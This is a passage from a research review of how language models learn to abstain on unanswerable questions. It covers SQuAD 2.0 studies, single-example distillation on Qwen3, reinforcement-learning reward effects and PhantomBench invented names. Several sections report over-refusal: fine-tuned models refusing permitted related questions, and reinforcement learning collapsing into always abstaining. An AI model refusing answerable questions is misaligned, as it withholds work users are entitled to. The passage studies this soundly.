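The best model scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstained. About half of its wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting phrase. Models soon improved, and according to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), they overtook people on these questions. They still struggled with unanswerable questions that had arisen naturally in other datasets, so they may have learned how crowd workers write unanswerable questions.

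Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) tested this in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* They trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and gave it simple questions about single sentences. Some sentences contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, they paired "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" with a question about where the loss happened. Other sentences contained nothing that could pass for an answer, such as "He was arrested for his crimes" paired with a question about when the arrest happened. They also tried training BERT first on the two-sentence task from the scrambled-text experiments, where the possible answers are "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions.

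| BERT's training | SQuAD 2.0 questions | New questions, tempting answer | New questions, no candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 78.4% | 20.8% | 28.5% |
| Two-sentence task, then SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2% | 46.4% | 75.6% |
| Same, with "neither" merged into "follows" | 81.1% | 26.0% | 47.2% |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 gave an answer to about seven in ten questions of the easiest type. SQuAD 2.0 had probably not prepared the model for these questions, because the dataset's crowd workers always had to make sure the passage contained a tempting answer. The new passages were also much shorter, which may have contributed to the errors, although the model still scored 62 on new questions that had an answer.

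The two-sentence task greatly improved results on the new questions but barely changed them on SQuAD 2.0. It also raised the score on new answerable questions, to 72, so the model had not just become more reluctant to answer. Most of the benefit on unanswerable questions depended on the "neither" label, which marks a second sentence that the first leaves open. Without that label, the model did best of the three on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but far worse on the new ones. A high score on the dataset used for training is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on new questions.

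### Questions whose meaning has changed

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that models rely on shallow cues. A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 correctly answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with "San Mateo", at 98% confidence. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the model gave the same answer at 99% confidence.

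A program searched for such questions by replacing names in a question with others of the same type until the model gave its original answer with higher confidence or the search ran out of attempts. It succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that the model had answered. In a sample of 100 successes, 84 of the altered questions were well formed and needed a different answer or none. In these cases, the model was evidently ignoring part of the question. But this is a worst-case test, and a single random replacement would succeed less often.

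Training on SQuAD 2.0 had still helped the model. With a small search budget, the program succeeded against it on 34% of questions, compared with 70% against a model trained on SQuAD 1.1. The comparison is only rough because the SQuAD 1.1 model had no way to abstain.

Welbl and colleagues then added questions with randomly swapped names to the training data and labelled them unanswerable. The larger search now succeeded on only 18.9% of questions, and on 20.7% when it used names that had never appeared in the training swaps, so the model had clearly not just memorised a list of names. Similar training also helped models that had practised only on passages with one date, person or number to choose between several, which suggests that they were reading more of the question. However, the model now sometimes abstained when it should have answered. On ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions, its score fell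 from 77.1 to 72.2 where there was an answer and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 where there was none.

### Training on errors in one foreign dataset

In all of these experiments, the training examples that called for abstention were ones the system should never answer. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) instead studied questions the system might answer correctly. They trained BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on equal mixes of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, whose passages came from sources such as news articles and web search results. Every question had an answer. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, and between 18% and 48% of those from the other datasets, depending on the dataset.

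At 60% confidence, BERT was right about 80% of the time on the SQuAD half of the test but only 45% of the time on the half from outside SQuAD. Any single confidence threshold would therefore accept too many wrong answers to the outside questions or reject too many correct answers to the SQuAD questions.

To correct this, they trained a small separate model to predict whether BERT's answer was right from only seven numbers: the passage length, the answer length, and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one foreign dataset, and the test used a different foreign dataset. The table gives the average coverage over all 20 pairings, at thresholds where 80% or 90% of the answers given were right.

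| Method for choosing what to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's confidence, after also training BERT on the known foreign dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the known foreign dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Origin predictor, with the same data and features | 37.9% | 14.3% |
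| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The origin predictor learned to tell SQuAD questions from foreign ones, and the system answered those that looked most like SQuAD. This worked worse than choosing questions by BERT's own confidence. Even perfect detection would have allowed only about 51% coverage at 80% accuracy. With no other information, the system would answer all the SQuAD questions first, covering half the test with 81% accuracy, and then add foreign questions in random order. BERT was right on only about 39% of those on average, so accuracy would quickly fall to 80%. The error predictor does better because it can accept a foreign question that BERT probably got right and reject a SQuAD question that it probably got wrong.

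It is less clear how much the error predictor learned from mistakes on foreign datasets. It improved coverage at 80% accuracy by 7.8 points over BERT's confidence, but training on SQuAD alone gave 5.4 of those points, and adding the known foreign dataset gave only 2.4. The benefit was larger when the two foreign datasets were similar, such as when both used web snippets. No other dataset helped much with questions that require combining several facts. Removing passage length from the predictor's inputs lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Length is a reasonable sign of difficulty, because longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, but it also helps identify which dataset a question came from, so the predictor may have relied partly on a surface cue.

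Kamath and colleagues also tested whether training on unanswerable questions helps a system recognise its own mistakes. They retrained BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which includes tens of thousands of such questions, and found almost no difference. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, went from 18.47 to 18.38 with the error predictor and from 20.54 to 20.81 with BERT's confidence alone. The error predictor also did little to identify unanswerable questions. When the team used it to decide which SQuAD 2.0 questions were unanswerable, the system scored 54.0%, against 48.9% for a trivial baseline.

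### Which view this favours

The near tests moderately favour the surface-cue view, which explains why BERT could reject SQuAD 2.0's difficult questions and then invent a date for an arrest. But a strict version of the view is wrong, because Welbl and colleagues' training worked on new names and the two-sentence task improved abstention on a different kind of question. Both kinds of training required the model to compare the details of two texts, which may be why they generalized.

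The own-errors view has the best support on the narrower question of recognising likely mistakes, because Kamath and colleagues changed the labels but kept the same data and features. But this was one experiment with one small model, and most of the gain did not require transfer from one foreign dataset to another.

The latent-awareness view is hardest to judge here. Claude's result on CLINC150 fits it, because a broadly pretrained model recognised most unsupported requests without examples. However, Claude was given the list of intents, and nobody tested it before and after practice at abstaining. BERT's failures are weak evidence against the view, because it assumes much broader pretraining than BERT had.

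## Does practice on one kind of unanswerable question carry over to others?

Modern language models are a fairer test of the latent-awareness view than BERT. The strongest evidence for the view so far is Li and Gu's experiment, in which training on a single payphone problem made Qwen3-4B abstain far more often on unanswerable questions. Other teams trained models on thousands of questions, and in some of their tests the models stopped abstaining when the conditions changed.

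### Training on one problem

The payphone problem leaves out the sentence that gives the first rate, 25 cents a minute. Each update has three steps:

1. The model writes 32 answers to the problem, with no instruction about abstaining.
2. The frozen copy, whose prompt includes the instruction to abstain if a question is unanswerable, reads the same answers. At every point in an answer, it gives a probability for each possible next word fragment.
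3. The training compares these probabilities with the model's own and moves the model slightly towards the copy.

After ten updates, the model has learned from 320 of its own answers without being told the right response, or even that the problem is unanswerable.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/t), where q is the model's probability for a fragment and t is the copy's. Suppose the model has just written that the first rate is missing. It might give 80% to continuing with an assumption and 20% to stopping, while the copy gives 30% and 70%, which makes the divergence 0.53. The divergence is zero where their probabilities match, as they do on most of the arithmetic. The average over the payphone answers was only 0.04 at the start, so the training signal probably came from a few places where the probabilities differed widely.

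The table shows the rate of correct abstention on 404 unanswerable test questions. Only the second column of results comes from tests that included the instruction.

| Model | Before training | With the instruction in the prompt | After training on 1,120 mixed questions | After training on the payphone problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
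| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% |

For the 4B model, adding the instruction alone gave 28 of the 39 points. Training the model to imitate that behaviour made the effect permanent and added the other 11 points. However, the trained model declined 3.2% of answerable questions (false abstention), compared with 0.6% with the instruction alone.

The larger set did worse partly because two-fifths of its questions were answerable, and the model and its copy already agreed on those. Training the 4B model on 672 unanswerable questions alone gave 83.4%. The smallest model's overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates but fell to 73.1% by the tenth, below the 75.5% it reached with the instruction.

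Of the 404 unanswerable questions, 325 are mathematical. Transfer to science was still substantial, where the 4B model's abstention rate nearly tripled to 72.5%. One science question asks for "its oscillation frequency" and offers four formulas without describing the system.

### Could a surface cue explain it?

Li and Gu repeated the training with other single examples, some of them answerable. These are the results for the 4B model:

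| Training example | Correct abstention | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Payphone problem, first rate missing | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone problem, first rate restored | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Solvable problem about picking apples | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Solvable algebra problem | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Vague question without mathematics (average of five) | 76.7% | 5.4% |
| Similar question with the necessary rule supplied | 49.8% | 0.0% |
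| Request to answer "a general question" | 76.2% | 0.6% |

Besides the restored payphone problem, the most informative control is the set of vague questions, where about three quarters of the gain remained. One of them asks which of several unlabelled items comes first under an undisclosed ordering. It has no numbers and no topic in common with the test, so a vocabulary cue is very unlikely to explain the remaining gain.

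A more abstract cue, a reference to something the question never mentions, is harder to rule out. The shortened payphone problem refers to "that price" without having given a price, and the science question refers to "its" frequency without saying what "it" is. Training could have taught the model to look for such references. This may have helped, but it can't explain everything, because many test problems omit a quantity without referring to it.

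Li and Gu's explanation also doesn't easily account for the apple problem. Training on it raised correct abstention by 14 points, even though the problem has no missing information. Perhaps imitating the instructed copy on any question transfers a little of the instruction's effect.

They also ranked 599 supposedly unanswerable problems by how much the model and its copy disagreed. Training on problems from the top or middle of the ranking gave correct abstention rates of 80% or more, but training on the bottom two problems gave about 48%. Li and Gu describe these two as complicated puzzles on which even the copy hesitates. One of them, though, is solvable. The task is to find the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and the largest is three times the smallest. The angles sum to 180°, so the answer is 90°, and the copy was right not to abstain. The test questions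 on elementary mathematics come from the same project, so some of them may be solvable too.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In one test problem, John had six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour, and the task is to find the total cost. Before training, Qwen3-4B recognized in its reasoning that the number and length of the sessions were missing. It then reasoned that the user presumably expected a number, assumed one hour a week, and answered $750. After training, it considered the same assumption, rejected it and abstained.

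To count such cases, Li and Gu had a second language model read the reasoning without the final answer and judge whether it identified a missing premise or similar flaw. Before training, the second model judged that Qwen3-4B's reasoning had identified a flaw in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, yet Qwen3-4B still answered 135 of those 316 (42.7%). After training, it answered 16 of the 356 questions in which its reasoning was judged to have identified a flaw (4.5%). This drop accounts for about three quarters of the overall improvement.

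Li and Gu also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the original model's internal activity. Its average AUROC was 95.7% on the original model and 95.5% when they applied it to the trained model. The latent-awareness view predicts this result, which also fits the commit-abstain circuit described earlier. However, the probe was trained on only 81 problems and tested on 84, all mathematical, so the result does not show that the same signal covers history and science.

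The changes to the model's parameters support the same conclusion. The payphone problem initially pushed them in a similar direction to a batch of other unanswerable problems, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. For the version of the problem with the rate restored, the similarity was 0.52. The similarity to safety refusal was −0.03, and the trained model still refused none of 64 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

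*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between recognition and behaviour in five reasoning models. The researchers told the models not to add assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of unanswerable competition problems. Some of the failures were endless loops of reasoning. When the researchers interrupted these loops and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the cases. A method that monitors the internal signal and encourages the model to abstain raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 47% to 75%, with no retraining and almost no change in accuracy on solvable problems.

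Li and Gu note that their method requires a model that already responds at least partly to an instruction to abstain, and that it will not fix factual errors that neither the model nor its copy detects. They tested only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also report that longer training gradually raises false abstention on hard science questions, where a real knowledge gap can look like a missing premise. The average false abstention rate of 3.2%, or about 11 of 340 answerable questions, may hide this increase, because only 40 of the 340 were graduate-level science. Some of these abstentions may have been honest, because the measure doesn't check whether the model would have answered correctly.

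### From missing numbers to unknowable facts

A missing rate and a missing physical system are the same kind of flaw. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested transfer between less similar kinds of question. They trained four models by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, replacing 10% of the problems with versions made unanswerable by deleting information, making it vague or adding contradictions. They then tested the models on questions that included SelfAware's, which have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located.

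The table compares abstention after ordinary training with abstention after the mixed training.

| Model | New unanswerable mathematics | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

For the three larger models, this is strong evidence that abstention can carry over from one kind of unanswerable question to another. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in practice. Its average abstention rate stayed near 15% when the share was 10% but reached about 90% when it was 30%.

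Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions, which is a weakness because a model that had learned to write "I don't know" whenever a question was not about mathematics would get a perfect score on SelfAware. The 7B models did abstain more often on SelfAware than on the unanswerable mathematics they had practised. Accuracy on solvable mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 points on one small competition set.

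Their reward also differs from the answer-or-abstain scores described earlier. The model earns one point for correctly answering a solvable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise, so abstaining on a solvable problem scores the same as getting it wrong. If the model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and has a chance r of solving it if it is answerable, abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)r. When u is 10%, abstaining is better only if r is below about 11%. The reward therefore trains the model to recognise flawed problems but gives it little reason to abstain on sound problems that it usually gets wrong.

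About 13% of the unanswerable versions in a hand-checked sample were also faulty. If the full training set was similar, training sometimes rewarded abstaining on problems that had an answer.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports similar transfer in a model with 3 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained more often on two collections of unanswerable questions that it had not seen in training, and scored 91.4% on SelfAware.

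Learning to abstain on problems a model would get wrong can also carry over to unanswerable questions. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with an intermediate reward for abstaining and none for errors. Each problem included a sentence telling the model how cautious to be, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. They then tested the model on AbstentionBench, which covers history, medicine, geography and other subjects and includes questions that are underspecified or have no known answer. Its F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with a mildly cautious instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 0.590.

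The test shows transfer beyond mathematics, but the result depends heavily on a sentence in the prompt. When the prompt used the mild caution, the trained model did worse than the ordinary one.

None of these tests measures how a model treats wrong answers about real facts. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that judging whether a question is answerable requires different signals from judging whether the model's answer is correct.

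### When abstention fails to carry over

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on questions about who held a post or was in a relationship at a given time. For the question of who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, the correct response is "No Answer", because she had divorced in 1965. They then tested the models' abstention on SQuAD 2.0 and two multiple-choice tests.

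The table shows abstentions on SQuAD 2.0, where 1,531 of the test questions were unanswerable. Supervised training means imitating reference answers.

| Model and training (easier temporal questions) | Correct abstentions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 193 | 19 |
| 7B, supervised training | 1,062 | 330 |
| 1.5B, before training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B, supervised training | 1,052 | 665 |
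| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalize, but the 7B model partly succeeded. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 13% to 69%, and about three quarters of its abstentions were correct. It did much worse on the multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, correct abstentions rose from 7 to 33 out of 240, while false abstentions rose from 44 to 134.

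Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstention, but it is unclear how much the model had learned to abstain before that. On the easier temporal questions, the model abstained correctly more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, but on the harder ones it tended not to abstain.

The reward can explain much of this. Abstaining correctly earned 1 point, and a perfect answer earned 2. In the easier training set, only 12.4% of questions were unanswerable. A model that couldn't tell which ones they were would average 0.12 points by always abstaining, and would do better by always answering if its answers to the answerable questions averaged more than 0.14 points. When the team raised the unanswerable share to 50%, always abstaining would have averaged 0.5 points, and always answering would have done better only if those answers averaged more than 1 point. The model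 ended up always abstaining. Arora and colleagues saw the same result with standard reinforcement learning, and showed that once a model almost always abstains, the training signal that could get it to answer again becomes vanishingly small.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an even sharper failure in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, although their main training worked well. That training, which included trivia and unanswerable mathematics, raised Qwen3-4B's score on unanswerable mathematics from 5.5% to 78.1% and its score on SelfAware from 53.9% to 93.4%. In a separate experiment, they put an explicit instruction to write "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

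This is surprising, since half of the training took place without the instruction. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model writes. Suppose a model without the instruction says "I don't know" once in 10,000 replies and writes 16 replies per question. On 99.8% of unanswerable questions, all 16 replies are wrong answers that earn the same score, so the training has nothing to reinforce. With the instruction, the model abstains often enough to be rewarded for it, and it learns to abstain when the instruction is present.

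Grading may have contributed too. Li and Gu's judge counted any clear statement that information was missing as abstention, and Qwen3-4B abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions with no instruction. A check for set phrases such as "I don't know" would miss many of these replies. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, which is sensible but makes abstention depend on whoever writes the prompt.

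### Refusing a topic

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) studies how refusal spreads when it doesn't depend on what the model knows. Its benchmark, SELECT, contains 394 harmless concepts arranged from general to specific. A model that must refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans.

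Across the techniques tested, refusal was about 19 points lower for more specific concepts than for the target itself. With supervised fine-tuning, the drop was only 7 points, but the training examples had included more specific concepts, so the models were partly tested on what they had practised. Fine-tuning also made refusal too broad, as the four fine-tuned models refused about three in ten questions about related concepts that they should have answered.

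A model can evidently apply a rule both too narrowly and too broadly. Vasisht and colleagues found that missing knowledge, such as not knowing that something is a river, explained at most 35% of the failures to refuse specific concepts. But SELECT is only indirect evidence here, because models have plenty of information about rivers and the training doesn't encourage them to use any signal of doubt.

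### Which differences could explain the conflict

| Experiment | Model size | What the model learned from | Abstention on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gu | 1.7B to 8B | Its own answers, compared with an instructed copy at every word fragment | Rose at all sizes, most at 4B and 8B, with no instruction |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.5B to 8B | Its own answers, scored as a whole | Rose greatly at 7B and 8B, with an instruction |
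| Wang and colleagues, instruction in half of prompts | 4B or 7B | Its own answers, scored as a whole | Zero without the instruction |
| Zhou and colleagues, supervised | 1.5B and 7B | Reference answers | Rose on SQuAD 2.0 at 7B, with many more false abstentions |
| Zhou and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 1.5B | Another model's reasoning, then its own answers scored as a whole | Almost disappeared |

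Model size probably matters, because the weakest results in three of the studies came from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Li and Gu's smallest model lost some of its progress during training. But size can't explain why removing an instruction reduced abstention to zero in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because their models were as large as the one that succeeded on the payphone problem.

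Learning from self-generated answers doesn't explain why some models succeeded and others failed either. Wang and colleagues' model failed even though it learned from its own answers, and Zhou and colleagues' 7B model partly succeeded after learning from reference answers.

The type of training signal is a better candidate. Training with a score for the whole answer relies on the model sometimes abstaining by chance, and on the balance between answerable and unanswerable questions. Li and Gu's copy avoids both problems because it can show the model where to stop even if none of the 32 answers abstains, and it gives no score that the model could maximise by always abstaining.

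But this advantage depends on what the copy can already do. The instruction alone raised the 4B model's correct abstention to 74.8%, so the copy was a fairly good guide, and the model learned almost nothing from problems on which the two agreed. Shi and colleagues' larger models abstained far less before training and still improved greatly, so not every method requires prior ability. However, every prompt in their training and testing included an instruction. Of these experiments, only the payphone experiment trained models to abstain without an instruction and then found that they did so on new topics, and nearly all of its evidence concerns questions with something missing.

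## Does practice on unanswerable questions make a model admit what it does not know?

Practice on unanswerable questions leads to honest abstention only if it also makes a model abstain when it doesn't know a fact, such as a minor politician's date of birth.

Many tests of abstention can't detect whether a model admits that an answerable question is too hard for it. Arora and colleagues note that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model gets no credit for abstaining on a sound problem because of its difficulty. Li and Gu's payphone training worked well on questions with something missing, but left the rate of mistakes on answerable ones almost unchanged.

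*DeclineCraft* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its 1,000 questions come with retrieved documents, and a model may answer from these or from its own knowledge. The study compared three models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1, with the models they started from. All three became better at abstaining when they should, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions, and their overall trade-off between the two was no better than that of other models. Trust-Align 3B, for example, abstained on 395 answerable questions. Other systems answered 65.7% of these correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions, so the ones it skipped were barely harder than average. Its training taught it to abstain whenever the documents did not contain the answer, even if it knew the answer.

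### Two ways to get a fact wrong

Some knowledge gaps may be much harder for a model to notice than others. Cheang and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of wrong answer. A model that has learned almost nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, a plausible city with little connection to her name. A model may also say that Obama was born in Chicago, but that mistake comes from an association between his name and the city.

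The actual experiments used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. As described earlier, the team separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the person's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, so blocking it forces the model to answer largely without knowing who the question is about. They measured how much the predictions changed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

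JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, M is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" 80% when it can use the name and 5% when it can't. If all other answers count as one, the divergence is 0.33. If "Portland" only falls from 10% to 5%, the divergence is 0.005.

Wrong answers that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does count as association errors, and the rest count as weakly linked errors. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers must also fall below it, and an error just below it may still depend heavily on the name. With this threshold, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association errors and 7,381 weakly linked errors.

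### What the errors look like inside the model

Earlier research suggests that a language model recalls a fact in three steps. Its early layers gather information about the person where the name appears in the prompt, its middle layers pass this information to the end of the prompt, and its upper layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues compared the three kinds of answer at each step.

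When the model reads the name, its internal state is a long list of numbers whose overall size roughly measures how strongly the name activates the model. This size was almost the same for association errors and correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for weakly linked errors.

Information also flowed strongly from the name to the end of the prompt for both correct answers and association errors. The team used this same flow to define the groups, which partly guarantees the result. But when the team corrupted the internal states at the name or at the last word, association errors again behaved like correct answers.

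By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between states at the end of the prompt had fallen to about 0.2 within both the correct answers and the association errors, but was still about 0.5 within the weakly linked errors. This is probably because a familiar name moves the state in a direction specific to that name, while an unfamiliar name leaves it close to the state produced by the prompt's shared wording. Weakly linked errors therefore form a recognisable cluster, while association errors are scattered among the correct answers.

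The team then tested how well various signals could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Weakly linked errors | Association errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last word | 93% | 69% |
| Attention to the name | 92% | 58% |
| Internal state at the name | 91% | 65% |
| Popularity of the person | 87% | 48% |
| Probability of the answer | 86% | 49% |
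| Agreement among five sampled answers | 84% | 62% |

The model's confidence, measured as the probability of its answer, was useless for spotting association errors. The person's popularity, which can be measured without access to the model, detected weakly linked errors about as well as confidence did. This supports Cheang and colleagues' view that such signals mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person. But the internal state at the last word reached 69% on association errors, so it contains some information about whether the answer is true.

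In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers to each question and found a similar divide between wrong answers that came up repeatedly and those that changed from sample to sample. The repeated errors were harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, even with measures not used to sort the errors. Their share of all errors ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and dataset. Two of the models both gave wrong answers to 347 questions. On 181 of these, the first model repeated its mistake while the second model's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. So the question alone doesn't determine which kind of error a model will make.

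### Training the model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues next trained Llama on 1,000 weakly linked errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 facts it had recalled correctly, each paired with its original answer. They tested it on 200 new questions of each type. It refused 82% of the weakly linked errors, 28% of the association errors and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

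The last two figures are 56 and 59 refusals out of 200, so when a name strongly activated the model, a refusal did not predict a wrong answer. The model seems to have learned to refuse when it recalls little about the person, which catches most errors about obscure people but not confusions about well-known ones.

Refusing some questions can still make the model more accurate on the ones it answers. On the most popular people in the dataset, Llama originally gave 52% correct answers, 14% association errors and 34% weakly linked errors. If the refusal rates from the test applied to this group, the model would answer 53% of the questions and get 69% of those right. But association errors, which can't be detected from the model's confidence, would rise from 29% of its mistakes to 62%. The model would also refuse nearly three in ten of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

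In the reverse experiment, the team trained the model to refuse association errors. It then refused 33% of new association errors and 23.5% of weakly linked ones. The 33% is only five points above the 28% achieved by training on the other kind, so poor transfer alone can't easily explain the 28%. The model may have no signal that this sort of training can easily use. However, the training was light, with a single pass through 2,000 examples that adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The 69% AUROC suggests that heavier training might do better.

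These questions were all real, and the weakly linked errors were the model's own mistakes on them. Such mistakes should be better practice for knowledge gaps than invented names or missing premises. If refusal training built from a model's own errors does not generalize to its association errors, there is little reason to expect training on nonsense to do so. Training on nonsense might still generalize to the weakly linked errors if a made-up name affects the model in much the same way as an obscure real one.

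### Invented names and rare ones

Jung and Gonen designed PhantomBench, the collection that includes the invented festivals, partly to study this resemblance. They invented 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, works and places. They made each term by blending parts of real words and substituting the blend for a word in a real phrase. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They made each name by joining a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a more specific fragment, such as "Intelligent Human".

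Jung and Gonen removed 28% of the candidates through a document search. They then checked about 2,260 of the remaining ones using a model with web search, which flagged 4.6% as real. Another 6.9% appeared in the documents in a slightly different form. Excluding either group barely changed the results.

Six open models treated the invented items as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether they existed, but in 33.4% when asked what they meant. The gap was much wider for some other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which went from 4% to 55% on invented terms at low reasoning effort. Models can evidently deny that something exists and still explain it when a question assumes it exists. This resembles Qwen3-4B noticing a missing rate and answering anyway, and a little practice might correct this kind of failure. But asking whether something exists also hints that it may not, so the lower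 figure doesn't necessarily show what the model would have recognised without the hint.

Larger models were not reliably better at recognizing invented terms. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model explained 51% of them as if they were real, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter model. This may be because larger models have learned more associations with the parts of a made-up name. Across seven models, invented names that more closely resembled a real one drew slightly more false explanations.

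The strong correlation between abstention on invented and rare real names, described earlier, is the main evidence that one can stand in for the other. Jung and Gonen also sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a similar name or asking for context. For a typical model, only about 9% of abstentions on invented names would have to change type to match the mix for rare names, compared with 43% to match the mix for common names. On common names, models more often accepted that the thing existed but said it had no particular date or place, which may be correct and needn't involve doubt about the subject.

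The resemblance has limits. Two people rated the invented events and works as less specific than rare real ones (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale), so training on the invented ones could teach a model to react to vague names. More importantly, Jung and Gonen counted a name as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the documents, and they did not compare abstention with whether the model could have answered correctly. A model that abstains on every rare name would look consistent in this test even if it knew many of the answers.

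Like Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B did well on invented names but also tended to abstain more than other models on real names with at least 500 appearances. Most models still abstained much more often on invented names than on common ones, so general caution explains only part of their success. Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen checked by hand, 11 still contained false information about something related.

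### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

Jung and Gonen did no training, so their results don't show why practice on one sort of unfamiliar question might affect another. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a possible mechanism. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards the same fixed answer. This default is close to the best answer the network could give if it had to ignore the input altogether:

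f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here L is the training loss and y_i is the correct answer to the i-th of N training examples. For a classifier with ten equally common classes and ordinary cross-entropy, the default is 10% for each class.

The drift seems to come from how layers combine their inputs. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds constants called biases. The weights respond mainly to patterns common in training. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated the output from the biases alone and found that it was close to the default.

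This is compatible with Hein and colleagues' proof of runaway confidence, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly studied more realistic changes, such as added noise or sketches of familiar objects. They report that adversarial inputs are an exception. The drift is also often incomplete. For example, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network stayed far above 10% confidence on noise.

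The default depends on the loss, so developers can choose one that favours abstention. In one experiment, a network learned to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A guess that ignores the picture is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. The network abstained more often as the team added noise to the test pictures, though it had never trained on noisy ones.

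Later training can change a language model's default response to unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model lacks the knowledge to learn the right answer to a training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning a "blind guess" that suits all such questions. It then falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

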